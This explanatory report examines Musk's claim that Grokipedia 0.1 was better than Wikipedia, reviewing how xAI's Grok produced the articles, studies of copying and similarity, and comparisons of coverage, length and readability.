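# Musk's claim that Grokipedia 0.1 was already better than Wikipedia

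## What did Musk claim, and what is being compared?

Grokipedia is an English-language online encyclopedia that xAI, Elon Musk's artificial-intelligence company, opened to the public on 27 October 2025. A computer program called Grok wrote some of its articles and adapted others from Wikipedia, the volunteer-written encyclopedia Musk wants it to displace. The site opened with 885,279 articles, about an eighth of the roughly 7 million in English Wikipedia. Its home page carried the version number 0.1, which software makers use for early drafts.

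"Version 1.0 will be 10X better," Musk wrote of Grokipedia on X, the social network he owns, "but even at 0.1 it's better than Wikipedia imo [in my opinion]." The copy of the post embedded by IT News Africa is dated 28 October 2025. It was still Monday the 27th in the United States, and Paoli (2025) gives that date in *Elon Musk's 'Grokipedia' cites Wikipedia as a source*.

Some reporters, including Huraira (2025) in *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia promises ‘10X better’ knowledge than Wikipedia*, left out the "imo". The "imo" makes the sentence a personal judgement, and Musk offered no measurement to support it. But opinions can be wrong, and whether one reference work is better than another depends largely on things that outsiders can check, such as how often its statements are false. Musk also seems to have read little of the site by the time he made the claim. Replying to Mark Kern, a game developer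 who had praised one of the articles, he wrote, "I'm reading these for the first time, btw", and added that Grok had generated about a million of them.

On Tuesday night, Musk made a bigger promise, telling another user that Grokipedia would exceed Wikipedia "by several orders of magnitude in breadth, depth and accuracy". *Musk's AI-powered Grokipedia* (Tuquero, 2025) quotes the post in full. Several orders of magnitude is roughly a thousandfold, which for breadth alone would require about 7 billion articles. The figure need not be taken literally, and the promise is a forecast, as is his line about version 1.0. Only his remark about version 0.1 described something that people could open and judge that day.

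Musk made that remark in October 2025. xAI released version 0.2 less than four weeks later and version 0.3 in September 2026, so the faults and merits of those versions do not settle whether he was right about 0.1.

### Two ways of making an encyclopedia

Wikipedia started in 2001. Hundreds of thousands of volunteers write it, and the Wikimedia Foundation, an American nonprofit, hosts it. Anyone can edit most pages, and changes appear at once. Each page has a public history of who changed what and when, so editors can compare versions and restore earlier ones. Editors discuss disagreements on a talk page attached to the article. Some volunteers have extra powers to deal with bad behaviour. 404 Media called Wikipedia's rules "byzantine" and noted that they make it hard to recruit new editors.

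Two of those rules matter most here. The first is that editors are supposed to cite published sources that other people can check. Editors also keep a public list, called Perennial Sources, that sorts often-discussed sources by how far they trust them. The second rule, neutral point of view, requires articles to present significant views fairly, without taking sides, and in proportion to the weight that reliable sources give each one. Neutrality therefore depends on which sources editors trust. If those sources all leaned one way, an encyclopedia could follow the rule faithfully and still lean the same way. Much of Musk's quarrel with Wikipedia is about this kind of bias.

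Wikipedia's text is under a free licence, Creative Commons Attribution-ShareAlike. Anyone may copy, change and sell it if they credit the source and let others reuse the result on the same terms. xAI could therefore lawfully use Wikipedia's text in a competing encyclopedia.

Grok is a family of large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce and analyse language. Such a model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next piece of text, based on its training and any documents it is given. It can produce an orderly article on almost any subject in minutes, but it can also produce false statements that are worded as confidently as true ones. Researchers call these errors hallucinations. Musk founded xAI in 2023, and Grok was answering users' questions on X before the company used it for encyclopedia articles. In February 2026 xAI became part of SpaceX, Musk's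 rocket company, which later renamed it SpaceXAI.

On Grokipedia, Grok takes over the volunteers' work of writing and checking. Readers can propose a change but cannot make one.

### How the project arose

Musk praised Wikipedia on its twentieth anniversary in 2021. By 2022 he was complaining that it was "losing its objectivity", and in 2023 he offered it $1 billion to change its name to a vulgar pun. Fortune (2023) reported that at a technology conference in November 2023, Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales was glad that language models were reading Wikipedia and "not just Elon Musk's Twitter". Wales had not heard of Grok when someone asked him about it.

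Musk's quarrel with Wikipedia then became more political. In December 2024 he called it "Wokepedia" and urged people to stop donating to it. The next month, many viewers likened a gesture he made at Donald Trump's second inauguration to a Nazi salute, and he attacked Wikipedia again over its account of the gesture.

Grokipedia came out of a conversation in September 2025 at a conference held by the *All-In* podcast. Musk was explaining how xAI was already using Grok to revise sources such as Wikipedia pages to benefit the model. Grok would identify what on a page was true, partly true, false or missing, then write a new version that removed the falsehoods, corrected the half-truths and added "the missing context". David Sacks, an investor who was then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, suggested publishing the results and calling them Grokipedia.

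At the end of September, Sacks wrote on X of a "market opportunity for AI to rewrite Wikipedia", this time taking into account "all the banned sources". Musk replied that xAI was doing this "for all human knowledge", and announced Grokipedia on 30 September. NTD's *Musk Announces Grokipedia Amid Growing Concerns of Bias on Wikipedia* reports that he invited engineers to help build a repository "vastly better than Wikipedia". He was therefore calling it superior before the public had anything to compare.

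Version 0.1 was due in the third week of October, but Musk postponed it, saying his team needed more time "to purge out the propaganda". The University of Technology Sydney quoted this explanation with some scepticism (UTS, 2025). The site went live the following Monday, 27 days after Musk announced the project, and was intermittently unavailable on its first day.

### The case against Wikipedia

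In a late September post reproduced by White (2025), a critic of Sacks, Sacks wrote, "An army of left-wing activists maintain the bios and fight reasonable corrections." He added that the slant spreads because Wikipedia often comes first in Google's results and AI companies train their models on it. Quillette (2026) quotes Musk calling the site "extremely left-biased" and "controlled by far-left activists". Elsewhere he called it an extension of "legacy media propaganda", meaning that it relies on newspapers and broadcasters such as *The New York Times* and NPR.

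This criticism contains two charges that need separate answers. The first is that Wikipedia's volunteers lean left and defend their text against fair objections. The second is that even an honest editor who follows the rules will reproduce the outlook of the outlets those rules favour. The second charge seems more serious, because recruiting more conservative editors would not fix the problem while the approved sources stayed the same. Grokipedia's own article on Wikipedia includes a version of this charge. Michigan Public's *What Wikipedia and Grokipedia are saying about each other* (2025) quotes the article's passage on how relying on such sources can reinforce narratives that "align with institutional biases in academia and media".

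Musk and Sacks are not Wikipedia's only critics. Larry Sanger, who founded the site with Wales and turned against it long ago, argues that it has taken on a worldview he calls "GASP" (globalist, academic, secular and progressive). In 2024 the Manhattan Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, published an analysis of how Wikipedia articles mention politicians. It found that the names of prominent left-leaning Americans tended to appear with more positive wording than those of their right-leaning counterparts. The researchers called their results "suggestive evidence" of bias, which is about as strong a claim as the method supports. The gap in tone could come from slanted editing or from differences in what the politicians did, and counting positive and negative words does not distinguish the two.

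In Trinity College Dublin's *Grokipedia*, the sociologist Taha Yasseri gives a less partisan explanation of how bias could arise. People who choose to contribute to Wikipedia tend to share motivations, values and often politics, so it can become biased without an organised effort by activists. Yasseri agreed with Musk that Wikipedia is biased, but expected an AI alternative to be at least as biased. He also pointed out that the volunteers who write Community Notes, the fact-checks on Musk's social network, cite Wikipedia more than any other outside source.

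Quillette gives a practical reason for having AI write an encyclopedia. Earlier rivals to Wikipedia mostly copied its method of having volunteers add and correct text, so editors and readers had little reason to switch. An AI-written site does not have to recruit volunteers, and it could in principle read more sources than they have time for and apply one standard across every article. This looks like a remedy if the problem is Wikipedia's editors. It does less to address the complaint about sources, since someone at xAI still has to decide which ones the model should trust, or let the model decide.

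### The first replies

The Wikimedia Foundation responded mildly within a day or so. The Verge printed its full statement in *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia contains copied Wikipedia pages*. The foundation began by acknowledging that it was still working out how Grokipedia operated. It credited Wikipedia's standing to open policies, volunteer oversight and a nonprofit owner that doesn't sell advertising or data. It added that many people had tried to make alternative versions of Wikipedia before without disrupting its work, and said, in a widely quoted line, that "even Grokipedia needs Wikipedia to exist".

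That is hard to dispute as a point about credit, but it is a weaker answer to Musk, because a site that took Wikipedia's text and really did remove the falsehoods would depend on Wikipedia completely and still be better. On 6 November, the foundation's product and technology chief, Selena Deckelmann, sent Tuquero a second statement, which put more emphasis on accountability. It said that Grokipedia was extracting volunteers' work selectively and filtering it through "opaque and unaccountable algorithms". This criticism more directly addresses whether the new site is any good.

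Wales spoke at a CNBC event in New York on 28 October. His remarks, which Rosenbaum reported in *Wikipedia founder Jimmy Wales isn’t worried about Elon Musk’s Grokipedia*, were sharper than the foundation's but also conceded more. He thought Musk was mistaken about "woke bias". He agreed that Wikipedia favours mainstream outlets, but was "completely unapologetic" about it, saying that Wikipedia does not "treat random crackpots the same as The New England Journal of Medicine". On sources, then, he and Musk disagree mainly about whether this preference is a fault.

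Wales's main prediction was that the models writing Grokipedia were "going to make massive errors". As evidence, he told the audience that he likes to ask each new chatbot who his wife is. She worked in British politics and is known without being famous, and he said the answer is always "plausible but wrong". He also described a German volunteer who wrote a program to check the ISBNs, the identifying numbers of books, in Wikipedia's citations. A cluster of bad ones came from a single contributor, who confessed to having asked ChatGPT for references and had been given books that didn't exist.

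The second story counts against both language models and Wikipedia, because a model invented sources and they got into Wikipedia before anyone noticed. But Wikipedia had a volunteer who could investigate and a public record that led to the culprit. Neither story is evidence about Grokipedia itself. Wales admitted he had not had time to look at it properly, and Musk was reading the articles for the first time, so their first verdicts were mostly expectations.

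Wales thought the public and the press give Wikipedia too much credit: "We are not as good as they think we are." He thought Wikipedians should take complaints of bias seriously and work harder at neutrality and careful sourcing. He saw a modest use for AI in finding facts in existing sources that a Wikipedia article has missed, but he objected to letting a model write the articles, and he has not softened on that. In February 2026, at a summit in New Delhi, he dismissed Grokipedia as "a cartoon imitation of an encyclopedia", Gizmodo reported.

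### What "better" can mean

Musk never defined "better" in the post. His other statements and Sacks's go most of the way, though, and they make a fair standard, since it is largely the one that the site's own backers chose:

- Coverage and readability. "Breadth" is how many subjects the encyclopedia has articles on, and "depth" is how much it offers on each. Readability has to go with them, because detail that a reader cannot find or get through is of little use.
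- Accuracy, the third item in Musk's list. He also gave the project's goal as "the truth, the whole truth and nothing but the truth", while granting, in the post quoted by Thurrott's *Elon Musk’s xAI Launches Grok-powered ‘Grokipedia’ Encyclopedia*, that "We will never be perfect".
- Sources. Sacks wanted an encyclopedia that used the outlets Wikipedia's editors shun. The test is whether a citation exists, whether it supports the sentence it follows, and whether its publisher deserves belief.
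- Neutrality, the reason Musk gave most often for building the site at all.
- Correction. Sacks accused Wikipedia's editors of fighting reasonable changes. Musk promised that readers could ask Grok to alter an article, and that it would either do so or explain why not.

A site can do well on one of these and badly on another, and doing well on one sometimes causes the weakness in another. A longer article has more room for mistakes. Accepting more sources brings in both facts and rumours that a strict editor would have left out. An article can be even-handed between a true account and a false one. Open editing allows vandalism as well as corrections, which is an old complaint about Wikipedia.

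Bill Adair, the journalist who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, reached this kind of split verdict in November 2026, when version 0.3 was online. Despite the title of his article, *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, Adair (2026) thought that Wikipedia could learn from Grokipedia, because AI had proved good at finding details in obscure parts of the internet. A reader might reasonably prefer such a site for finding leads to follow up, but not for getting a date right.

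The result also depends on which articles are compared. Where Grok left Wikipedia's text almost unchanged, the two encyclopedias will be about equally accurate and neutral, which does little to support either Musk or his critics. Any real difference has to come from the articles that Grok changed or wrote from scratch.

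## How was version 0.1 made, and how much of it came from Wikipedia?

On the 31 October 2025 episode of the *All-In* podcast, four days after the launch, a host asked Musk whether he had seeded Grokipedia with Wikipedia and how his team had made it. "Well, we used AI," Musk replied, according to Speak AI's machine transcript, *Elon Musk*. When the host pressed him, he described two steps.

First, xAI trained a version of Grok in what Musk called critical thinking. Given an argument, the model would identify its basic assumptions, judge whether they were likely to be true, and check whether they contradicted each other and whether the conclusion followed. Musk said this had been quite hard to achieve, and that a project like Grokipedia had only recently become possible.

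Second, xAI told this version of Grok to go through the million most popular Wikipedia articles and "add, modify and delete". Tuquero quotes Musk as saying that Grok was to research publicly available information on the internet, fix mistakes and "add a lot more context". Musk cared about context because he thinks propaganda often consists of technically true facts that give a false picture of a person or event.

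By Musk's account, Grok started from Wikipedia's articles, much as he had proposed in September. He explained less about how Grok decided what to change. Training in logic helps a model notice when a conclusion doesn't follow from its premises, but the model still needs a reliable source to know when a power station opened. When Musk described the two steps, he did not say how Grok chose between sources that disagreed.

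Many articles carried the label "Fact-checked by Grok". EDMO, the European Digital Media Observatory, notes that the label also gave the number of weeks since the check. It did not list the statements checked or the evidence used. Models from the same family wrote and checked the articles, so an error Grok learned in training could have survived both stages.

xAI has disclosed little else. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Musk Unveils Grokipedia, an AI-Built Alternative to Wikipedia* reports Musk's statements that the site was fully open source and that generating about a million articles had taken "a lot of compute". But the prompts, meaning the written instructions that xAI gave the model, are not public, as Yasseri (2025), in *How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?*, points out. Nor are the model's settings. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether people at xAI reviewed any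 of the articles, or why the site opened with 885,279 of them when Musk kept speaking of a million.

They also cannot see whether Grok had the same instructions for every article, although the articles suggest that it did not. The adapted articles ended with a footer stating that xAI had adapted the content from Wikipedia under a Creative Commons licence, and they came with a public log of Grok's changes to Wikipedia's text. The rewritten articles had neither. This may be why Michigan Public reported that readers could see an article's edit history while Tuquero found no such feature.

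### How to measure the resemblance

Reporters found near-copies of Wikipedia pages within hours of the launch, but a few examples cannot show how common copying was. Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, compared almost all of version 0.1 with Wikipedia. Between 28 and 30 October they downloaded 883,858 articles, or 99.8% of the site. They then matched articles by exact title with a copy of English Wikipedia from 28 October.

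Harold Triedman also works part-time as a contractor for Wikimedia Enterprise, the Wikimedia Foundation's data service for large users, which supplied the copy of Wikipedia. He states that he did the research independently of both organisations. His job gives him a stake in one of the two encyclopedias, but he and Mantzarlis published their scrape of Grokipedia and their analysis code, so others can check the results.

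Triedman and Mantzarlis cut every article into chunks of 250 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Neighbouring chunks overlapped by 100 tokens to reduce the effect of splitting a passage in an awkward place. A Google model called EmbeddingGemma then turned each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. Passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. The researchers compared each chunk of a Wikipedia article with every chunk of its Grokipedia counterpart and kept the closest match, so moving a paragraph would not by itself lower the score. They then averaged the chunks' similarity scores to get a score for the article.

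They compared vectors by cosine similarity, which multiplies the numbers in matching positions, adds up the products, and divides the total by the two vectors' lengths multiplied together. For (1, 2, 2) and (2, 2, 1), the products are 2, 4 and 2, which add up to 8. A vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers, which is √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3 for the first vector and also 3 for the second. The similarity is therefore 8 ÷ (3 × 3) = 8/9, or about 0.89. The score is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles.

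A score of 0.77 does not mean that Grok copied 77% of an article. The two vectors in the example score 0.89 even though they have the same number in only one of their three positions. Two historians who had never read each other's work would both describe the Battle of Hastings with the same kings, place and date, so their accounts would score well above zero even without a sentence in common. To judge how much copying a score of 0.77 indicates, one would need to know what two independently written encyclopedias usually score.

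High scores can also mislead, because inserting "not" may reverse a sentence's meaning while hardly changing the vector for a 250-token chunk. Triedman and Mantzarlis acknowledge that their measure can miss small changes of wording that alter how a reader understands an event.

### Near copies and rewrites

The footer appeared on 496,058 articles, 56% of those Triedman and Mantzarlis downloaded. These adapted articles had an average similarity to Wikipedia of 0.90, compared with 0.77 for the 385,139 rewritten articles. The two counts together fall about 2,700 short of the full scrape, too few to matter. Similarity was highest in an article's introduction and fell steadily down the page.

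The rewritten articles' scores formed two clusters, one much closer to Wikipedia than the other. Triedman and Mantzarlis suspected that the closer cluster consisted of shorter articles, but they had not confirmed this. Shorter articles would be closer if Grok tended to keep Wikipedia's opening and depart from it later.

Some articles without the footer contained passages that matched Wikipedia word for word. For example, both encyclopedias described West Bengal's Mejia Thermal Power Station in identical sentences, including the faulty phrase "Commissioned on 1996". Two writers working independently are very unlikely to make the same slip in the same place. Grok had copied the text, error included, without crediting Wikipedia. An article on Sono Sachiko, a member of the Japanese imperial family in the nineteenth century, also contained identical text but credited Wikipedia.

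Articles without a footer crediting Wikipedia rarely credited it in their footnotes either. Only 445 citations in all of version 0.1, about one in 100,000, linked to Wikipedia or another Wikimedia site.

Tuquero ran Grokipedia's article on "Monday" through the plagiarism checker Copyscape, which found a 96% match with Wikipedia's. Wikipedia's article listed 22 references, while Grokipedia's had none apart from the footer.

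Yasseri, who was sceptical about an AI alternative before the launch, took a different sample and used more measures. In the first version of his study, posted on 30 October 2025, he compared 382 pairs of articles and found an average similarity in meaning of 0.73. In a later version, he and Saeedeh Mohammadi compared 17,790 pairs and found an average of 0.86. Neither number is directly comparable with Triedman and Mantzarlis's scores, because the two teams processed the texts differently.

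For the larger study, Yasseri and Mohammadi looked on Grokipedia for the 20,000 most-edited articles on English Wikipedia. They downloaded the pages between 5 and 11 November, while version 0.1 was still online. One of their eight measures, three-word overlap, is much closer than cosine similarity to what people usually mean by copying. It counts the three-word sequences that two articles share and divides that count by the number of sequences in the article that has fewer. For example, "The plant opened in 1996" contains three such sequences, and "the plant was opened in 1996" contains four. They share only "opened in 1996", so the overlap is one third, even though the sentences mean the same thing.

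Across the 17,790 pairs, the average three-word overlap was 0.37, but few articles scored near that average. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, was 0.41. The maximum possible with that average is 0.48, which would require every pair to score either 0 or 1. Most pairs must therefore have been fairly close to one extreme or the other, so Grok either kept much of Wikipedia's wording or replaced nearly all of it.

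Mohammadi and Yasseri published the peer-reviewed results in the journal *PNAS* as *Selective divergence between Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles* (2026). They combined the eight measures into a single score, which captured 94% of the variation among them. The pairs again split into two groups, with the articles highly similar in 34% of pairs and divergent in the other 66%. They conclude that Grokipedia is a hybrid of articles that closely replicate Wikipedia and articles that Grok rewrote more extensively.

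The preprint went further and called Grokipedia a "synthetic derivative" of Wikipedia. That is a fair description of the highly similar group. For the rest, the scores cannot prove where the text came from, since any two articles on the same subject will have something in common. Musk's statement that Grok worked from Wikipedia's articles is better evidence. Even so, an article that began as Wikipedia's may keep hardly a phrase of the original, and a derivative article may be better or worse than the one it came from.

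### Which articles did Grok choose, and which did it rewrite?

Version 0.1 had about 12% as many articles as English Wikipedia. But Triedman and Mantzarlis found that the Wikipedia versions of those articles received more than 4.9 billion page views from human readers in October 2025, or 69% of English Wikipedia's total. This fits Musk's statement that Grok worked through the most popular articles. A typical reader would therefore have found the new site less empty than the article count alone makes it look.

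Triedman and Mantzarlis took a random sample of 30,000 articles and used two Wikimedia models to predict each one's topic and its grade on Wikipedia's quality scale. Grok was far more likely to rewrite articles in the two highest predicted grades than the others. Short or undeveloped articles were more likely to be adapted with their text largely intact. Popularity does not explain which of these articles Grok rewrote.

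This is an odd way to improve an encyclopedia, because Grok did the most work on the articles that were hardest to improve, at least if Wikipedia's grades are a reasonable guide to quality. A two-paragraph article with one reference is easy to improve, and an AI that can search the internet in minutes seems well suited to doing it. Articles that volunteers have polished for years are much harder to improve and easier to make worse. Musk might not accept Wikipedia's grades as a guide to quality. If the volunteers share a bias, they could give high grades to articles that are thorough and well written but slanted.

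Subjects that were mostly rewritten included biography, politics, history, religion, military affairs and business. Sport, literature, media and much of science and technology were mostly adapted. Triedman and Mantzarlis also looked at 2,056 articles from Wikipedia's list of controversial topics. Of these, 1,914 (93%) lacked the footer, compared with about 44% of the whole site. Their average similarity to Wikipedia was 0.73, against 0.82 for other articles.

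It seems likely, then, that xAI or Grok singled out the subjects on which Musk thought Wikipedia was biased, but the evidence doesn't prove it. Controversial subjects tend to have long articles and a lot written about them elsewhere, so even a politically neutral instruction to add context could have changed those articles more than others. Publishing the prompts would probably settle the matter.

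The pattern also casts some doubt on Musk's claim on the podcast that Grokipedia's physics articles were "much better than Wikipedia by far". Most of the articles on biology, computing, technology and engineering were adapted from Wikipedia. If physics was like these subjects, many of the articles he praised were lightly edited copies of Wikipedia's.

### What the licences allow

Wikipedia's licence requires xAI to give credit and to let others reuse the adapted text on the same terms, and xAI does both in the footer. Wikipedia's volunteers can therefore copy any improvement Grok makes to an adapted article into Wikipedia, as long as they credit Grokipedia.

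They cannot do the same with the rewritten articles. In November 2025, according to Triedman and Mantzarlis, xAI's terms of service treated these articles like output from the Grok chatbot. By late 2026 the site was applying its X Community License, which permits reuse for research and non-commercial purposes. Commercial users must also follow xAI's acceptable-use policy. Wikipedia lets anyone reuse its articles commercially without such a condition, so it could not accept text that carried one. The restrictions are also hard to reconcile with Musk's description of Grokipedia as fully open source, a term that normally means anyone may use and modify a work for any purpose.

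The passages copied without a footer are harder to defend. xAI has no right to remove the credit from Wikipedia's sentences and offer them under its own terms, as appears to have happened with the Mejia power station. Doing so is unfair to the volunteers who wrote them and makes the text harder to trace. But it doesn't make the text less accurate, so it counts for little against the claim that Grokipedia was the better encyclopedia.

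### What copying does to Musk's claim

A copied article can be better than the original only where the two differ. Some differences come from what Grok left out, such as the references in "Monday" or the pictures in the article on buttocks. Michigan Public found the buttocks article otherwise virtually identical to Wikipedia's. Other differences arise because volunteers keep editing the original after xAI has copied it.

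Grok's changes could be improvements. Wikipedia's article on the Canadian actress Ellen David covered her career in one long sentence listing her films. Triedman and Mantzarlis preferred Grokipedia's version, which had a readable summary and a table of her roles. Whether version 0.1 was better than Wikipedia depends on how often Grok made changes like that one, and how often it introduced errors or a slant instead.

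Because Grokipedia mixes adapted and rewritten articles, the result of any study of it can also depend largely on which articles are chosen. Suppose, for illustration, that adapted articles had as many errors as Wikipedia's and rewritten ones had twice as many. In a random sample of the site, where 44% of articles are rewritten, Grokipedia would have 44% more errors than Wikipedia. In a sample of controversial topics, where 93% are rewritten, it would have 93% more. Both figures would be correct, but the second would be a better measure of Grok's own writing, while the first would be closer to what someone opening articles at random would find.

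## Does Grokipedia cover more, and is it easier to read?

Musk put breadth first in his promise, but Grokipedia 0.1 had only about an eighth as many articles as English Wikipedia. It also covered few subjects that Wikipedia had missed. Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026), in *Wikipedia and Grokipedia*, traced nearly all of its entries to a Wikipedia article with the same title.

Grokipedia 0.1 covered popular subjects much better than obscure ones. Hadad and colleagues sorted Wikipedia's articles into four levels by monthly views and estimated the chance that an article at each level appeared in Grokipedia, holding the number of references and the amount of recent editing constant. The chance was 0.5% at the lowest level and 83% at the highest, so about one in six of even the most viewed articles was missing.

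Coverage of towns is also uneven. Batzdorfer and Tölkes (2026), in *Directional Semantic Drift Across Grokipedia Versions*, looked in late 2025 for the 1,000 most populous cities in the United States and the 1,000 most populous in Germany. Wikipedia had an article on every one. They found Grokipedia articles for 986 of the American cities but only 401 of the German ones, and smaller German towns were particularly likely to be missing. Grokipedia's titles were irregular, so they may have overlooked some pages, but probably not hundreds.

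### What six million articles means

Grokipedia then grew quickly. By August 2026, with version 0.2 online, its landing page gave its article count as over 6 million. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, found 5.9 million in its site map, the list of pages that a website publishes for search engines. English Wikipedia was still about a fifth larger, but it had been eight times larger less than a year before.

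Law (2026), in *Wikipedia vs Grokipedia*, reported a much lower figure of 737,930 pages in March 2026, fewer than Grokipedia had at launch. That figure counts only the pages found by the crawler at Ahrefs, the search-marketing company where Law works. The same crawler had found just 3.7 million pages on Wikipedia.

Even an accurate article count is a poor guide to how useful an encyclopedia is. According to DiResta and Robertson, millions of Grokipedia's minor pages had never had a visit. These pages may still be useful, since someone may need one later, and AI that can produce many articles at low cost should help most with obscure subjects. But a human may never have read them, whereas even a neglected Wikipedia article has usually been read by the volunteer who wrote it.

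The total also counts overlapping pages separately. In November 2026 Adair found himself on two pages. One was about him, and the other mixed up his life with that of a baseball coach with the same name. DiResta and Robertson do not estimate how common such overlaps are.

Grokipedia is only in English, while Wikipedia has 68 million articles in more than 300 languages, according to Adair. Many of those articles cover the same subjects, so Wikipedia covers fewer than 68 million subjects. A person who reads only Vietnamese can use Wikipedia but would need a translation tool to use Grokipedia.

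### How much longer are the articles?

Version 0.1 had a better claim to depth, if depth means length. Triedman and Mantzarlis found that about 96% of its articles had at least as many chunks of text as Wikipedia's versions. The median rewritten article had an outline (its structure of headings and sections) about 4.6 times as long as its Wikipedia counterpart's, and some outlines were dozens of times as long. This does not mean the articles had 4.6 times as many words.

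Grokipedia's lead is more modest when measured in words. In the 17,790 pairs of articles that Mohammadi and Yasseri compared, Grokipedia's averaged 7,662 words and Wikipedia's 6,280, a difference of 22%. The near-copies were almost equal in length. Where the two texts diverged, Grokipedia's averaged 8,983 words and Wikipedia's 6,915. But the sample consisted of the articles that Wikipedia's volunteers had edited most, many of which were already long, so Grok had less room to exceed them than it had on subjects that volunteers had neglected.

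Yasseri and Mohammadi's preprint also shows that Grokipedia's articles clustered around 7,000 words, while Wikipedia had more very short ones. This may mean Grok was writing to a target length whether or not the subject needed it.

Articles were much shorter in version 0.2, at least those on politicians. Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, found that articles on 1,394 members of governments around the world averaged around 15,500 words in version 0.1 and 6,500 in version 0.2. At 200 words a minute, the reading speed that Yasseri and Mohammadi assume, the average article went from taking nearly 80 minutes to read to a little over half an hour. Vlahos and colleagues warn that some earlier findings about Grokipedia may not hold to the same extent for the newer version.

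By March 2026, ordinary articles were only slightly longer on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia. Law compared 100,000 random pairs and found an average of 3,942 words on Grokipedia and 3,495 on Wikipedia, a difference of 13%, whereas Musk had promised an improvement of several orders of magnitude.

### What the extra text adds

Some of the best testimony for Grokipedia's depth comes from people who found a lot wrong with it. Adair, writing about version 0.3, credits it with adding content and context that Wikipedia often lacks, and thinks AI can bring balance to articles that need it. His own Wikipedia biography is one such article. He found no errors in it, but it highlights trivial events in his career, underplays larger ones and contains no criticism of his work. He has not tried to improve it because Wikipedia's conflict-of-interest policy prohibits people from editing their own biographies.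 It will stay as it is until a volunteer takes an interest, which may never happen for a journalist who is only moderately famous. Because Grok writes Grokipedia's articles, they don't depend on a volunteer's interest. This seems to be a real advantage, and it applies to a very large number of subjects.

The day after the launch, Wikipedia's estranged co-founder Larry Sanger (2025), in *Grokipedia: a first look*, judged the articles in version 0.1 to be mostly substantial and thought a reader could already learn a lot from them. The biggest revelation to him was that an encyclopedia free to use many kinds of sources produces "richer, more relevant detail". He had made that argument about sources for years, so he was not a neutral judge.

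Sanger also thinks that specialists in any field with a vast literature will find it thinly covered on Wikipedia, partly because Wikipedia resists primary sources such as original documents and research papers. He argues that Grokipedia could go much deeper if Musk paid for access to whole university libraries of books and journals. But he gave version 0.1's article about himself a C, and wrote that the site "isn't clearly better than Wikipedia right now". Sanger is one of Wikipedia's harshest critics and welcomed the new rival, so his verdict is hard to dismiss as hostility to Musk.

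Although DiResta and Robertson were writing about a breakdown in Grokipedia's editing system, they too said the site had "many well-structured and thorough articles". This was an impression, and they don't say how many articles fit that description. They also thought an AI-assisted encyclopedia, particularly one with people involved, could cover notable people and events more broadly and deeply.

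Grokipedia's clearer entry on the actress Ellen David suggests that Grok helps most where Wikipedia's article is thin. Wikipedia must have a great many thin articles, but in version 0.1 Grok was least likely to rewrite them.

### Repetition and padding

Much of the extra length was repetition. The article on Sanger in version 0.1 had 5,901 words, compared with 5,592 in Wikipedia's. It summarised his dissertation three times and described his conversion to Christianity in two sections, of three and four paragraphs. Sanger wrote that without the repetition it would certainly have been shorter than Wikipedia's article. He also complained of irrelevant details that gave the wrong emphasis, and of vague "word salads".

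Sanger expected the repetition to be easy to fix. A year later, when version 0.3 was online, Adair's entry was 5,600 words long, compared with 700 on Wikipedia. It explained PolitiFact's rating scale eight times and gave his academic title four times. Adair compared Grok to a student padding an essay to reach a word count and said he would give the writing a D. He called Wikipedia's version "nicely concise".

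Two men's biographies are too few to show how common the problem is, and both men know their subject too well to be typical readers. A stranger might welcome some of the background that bored Adair, but probably no reader needs the same rating scale explained eight times. At 200 words a minute, Grokipedia's article takes 28 minutes to read and Wikipedia's takes less than four.

Hadad and colleagues did a rough check of whether rewriting changed the substance of articles. They used software to turn articles on US politics, geopolitics and conspiracy theories into networks of people and organisations, with links for what each does to the others. The networks were largely alike on the two sites, so Grok seems mostly to have kept Wikipedia's account in these fields. But such a network would not show an added date or a clearer explanation, which are the sort of thing Adair and Sanger valued.

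### Is it easier to read?

Mohammadi and Yasseri measured readability with the Flesch–Kincaid grade, a formula that estimates how many years of American schooling a text requires. It uses only the length of sentences and words:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

Suppose a text averages 20 words a sentence and 1.6 syllables a word. Its Flesch-Kincaid grade is 7.8 + 18.88 − 15.59, or about 11, suitable for a 16-year-old. If the average sentence grows to 35 words and the syllables per word stay the same, the grade rises to about 17, beyond a four-year university degree.

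Grokipedia 0.1 was about as easy to read as Wikipedia where it kept Wikipedia's text, but much harder where Grok had rewritten it. In the rewritten articles, Grokipedia's average reading grade level was 16.9, compared with 10.9 for Wikipedia. In the near-copies, the averages were 10.0 for Grokipedia and 10.2 for Wikipedia. Across all the pairs, they were 14.5 and 10.7.

The formula ignores whether an article is well organised or makes sense, so a string of short, meaningless sentences would be graded as easy to read. The researchers also had to extract the text from the two sites by different methods, and a stray table or list can be counted as one very long sentence. But the near-copies went through the same process and scored about the same on both sites, so the difference in methods probably explains little of the gap. Sanger, who used no formula, also noticed the longer sentences and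 called the style "slightly turgid".

These grades apply only to version 0.1. The articles on politicians became shorter in version 0.2, but their sentences may still have been long. Adair complained about "turgid prose" in version 0.3, so the style had probably not improved much, at least in the articles he read.

Version 0.1 was also harder to navigate. LSE Impact Blog's *Grokipedia falls flat but AI is already rewriting Wikipedia* (2025) called the site "bare-bones", with a search bar that led to a block of text. Yasseri and Mohammadi found no images or links to related articles. Headings appeared about once every 220 words, compared with once every 160 on Wikipedia. The missing links matter most to beginners, who can click on an unfamiliar term on Wikipedia to read about it.

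xAI later fixed part of this. In March 2026 Law counted an average of 83 internal links on a Grokipedia page, compared with 144 on Wikipedia. There were still no images, while Wikipedia averaged 24 a page. For subjects such as anatomy, painting or birds, a picture can do more than several thousand words of description.

The most direct way to find out which encyclopedia is more pleasant to read would be to give people two articles on the same subject, hide where each came from, and ask which they preferred. Nobody appears to have published such a test. Yasseri and Mohammadi leave how readers judge the two sites to future research. A good test would also need to check what people learned, because earlier studies cited by Hadad and colleagues found that fluent text from a language model can make readers more confident that it is reliable. Some people may well prefer Grokipedia's longer articles,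 but there is no good estimate of how many.

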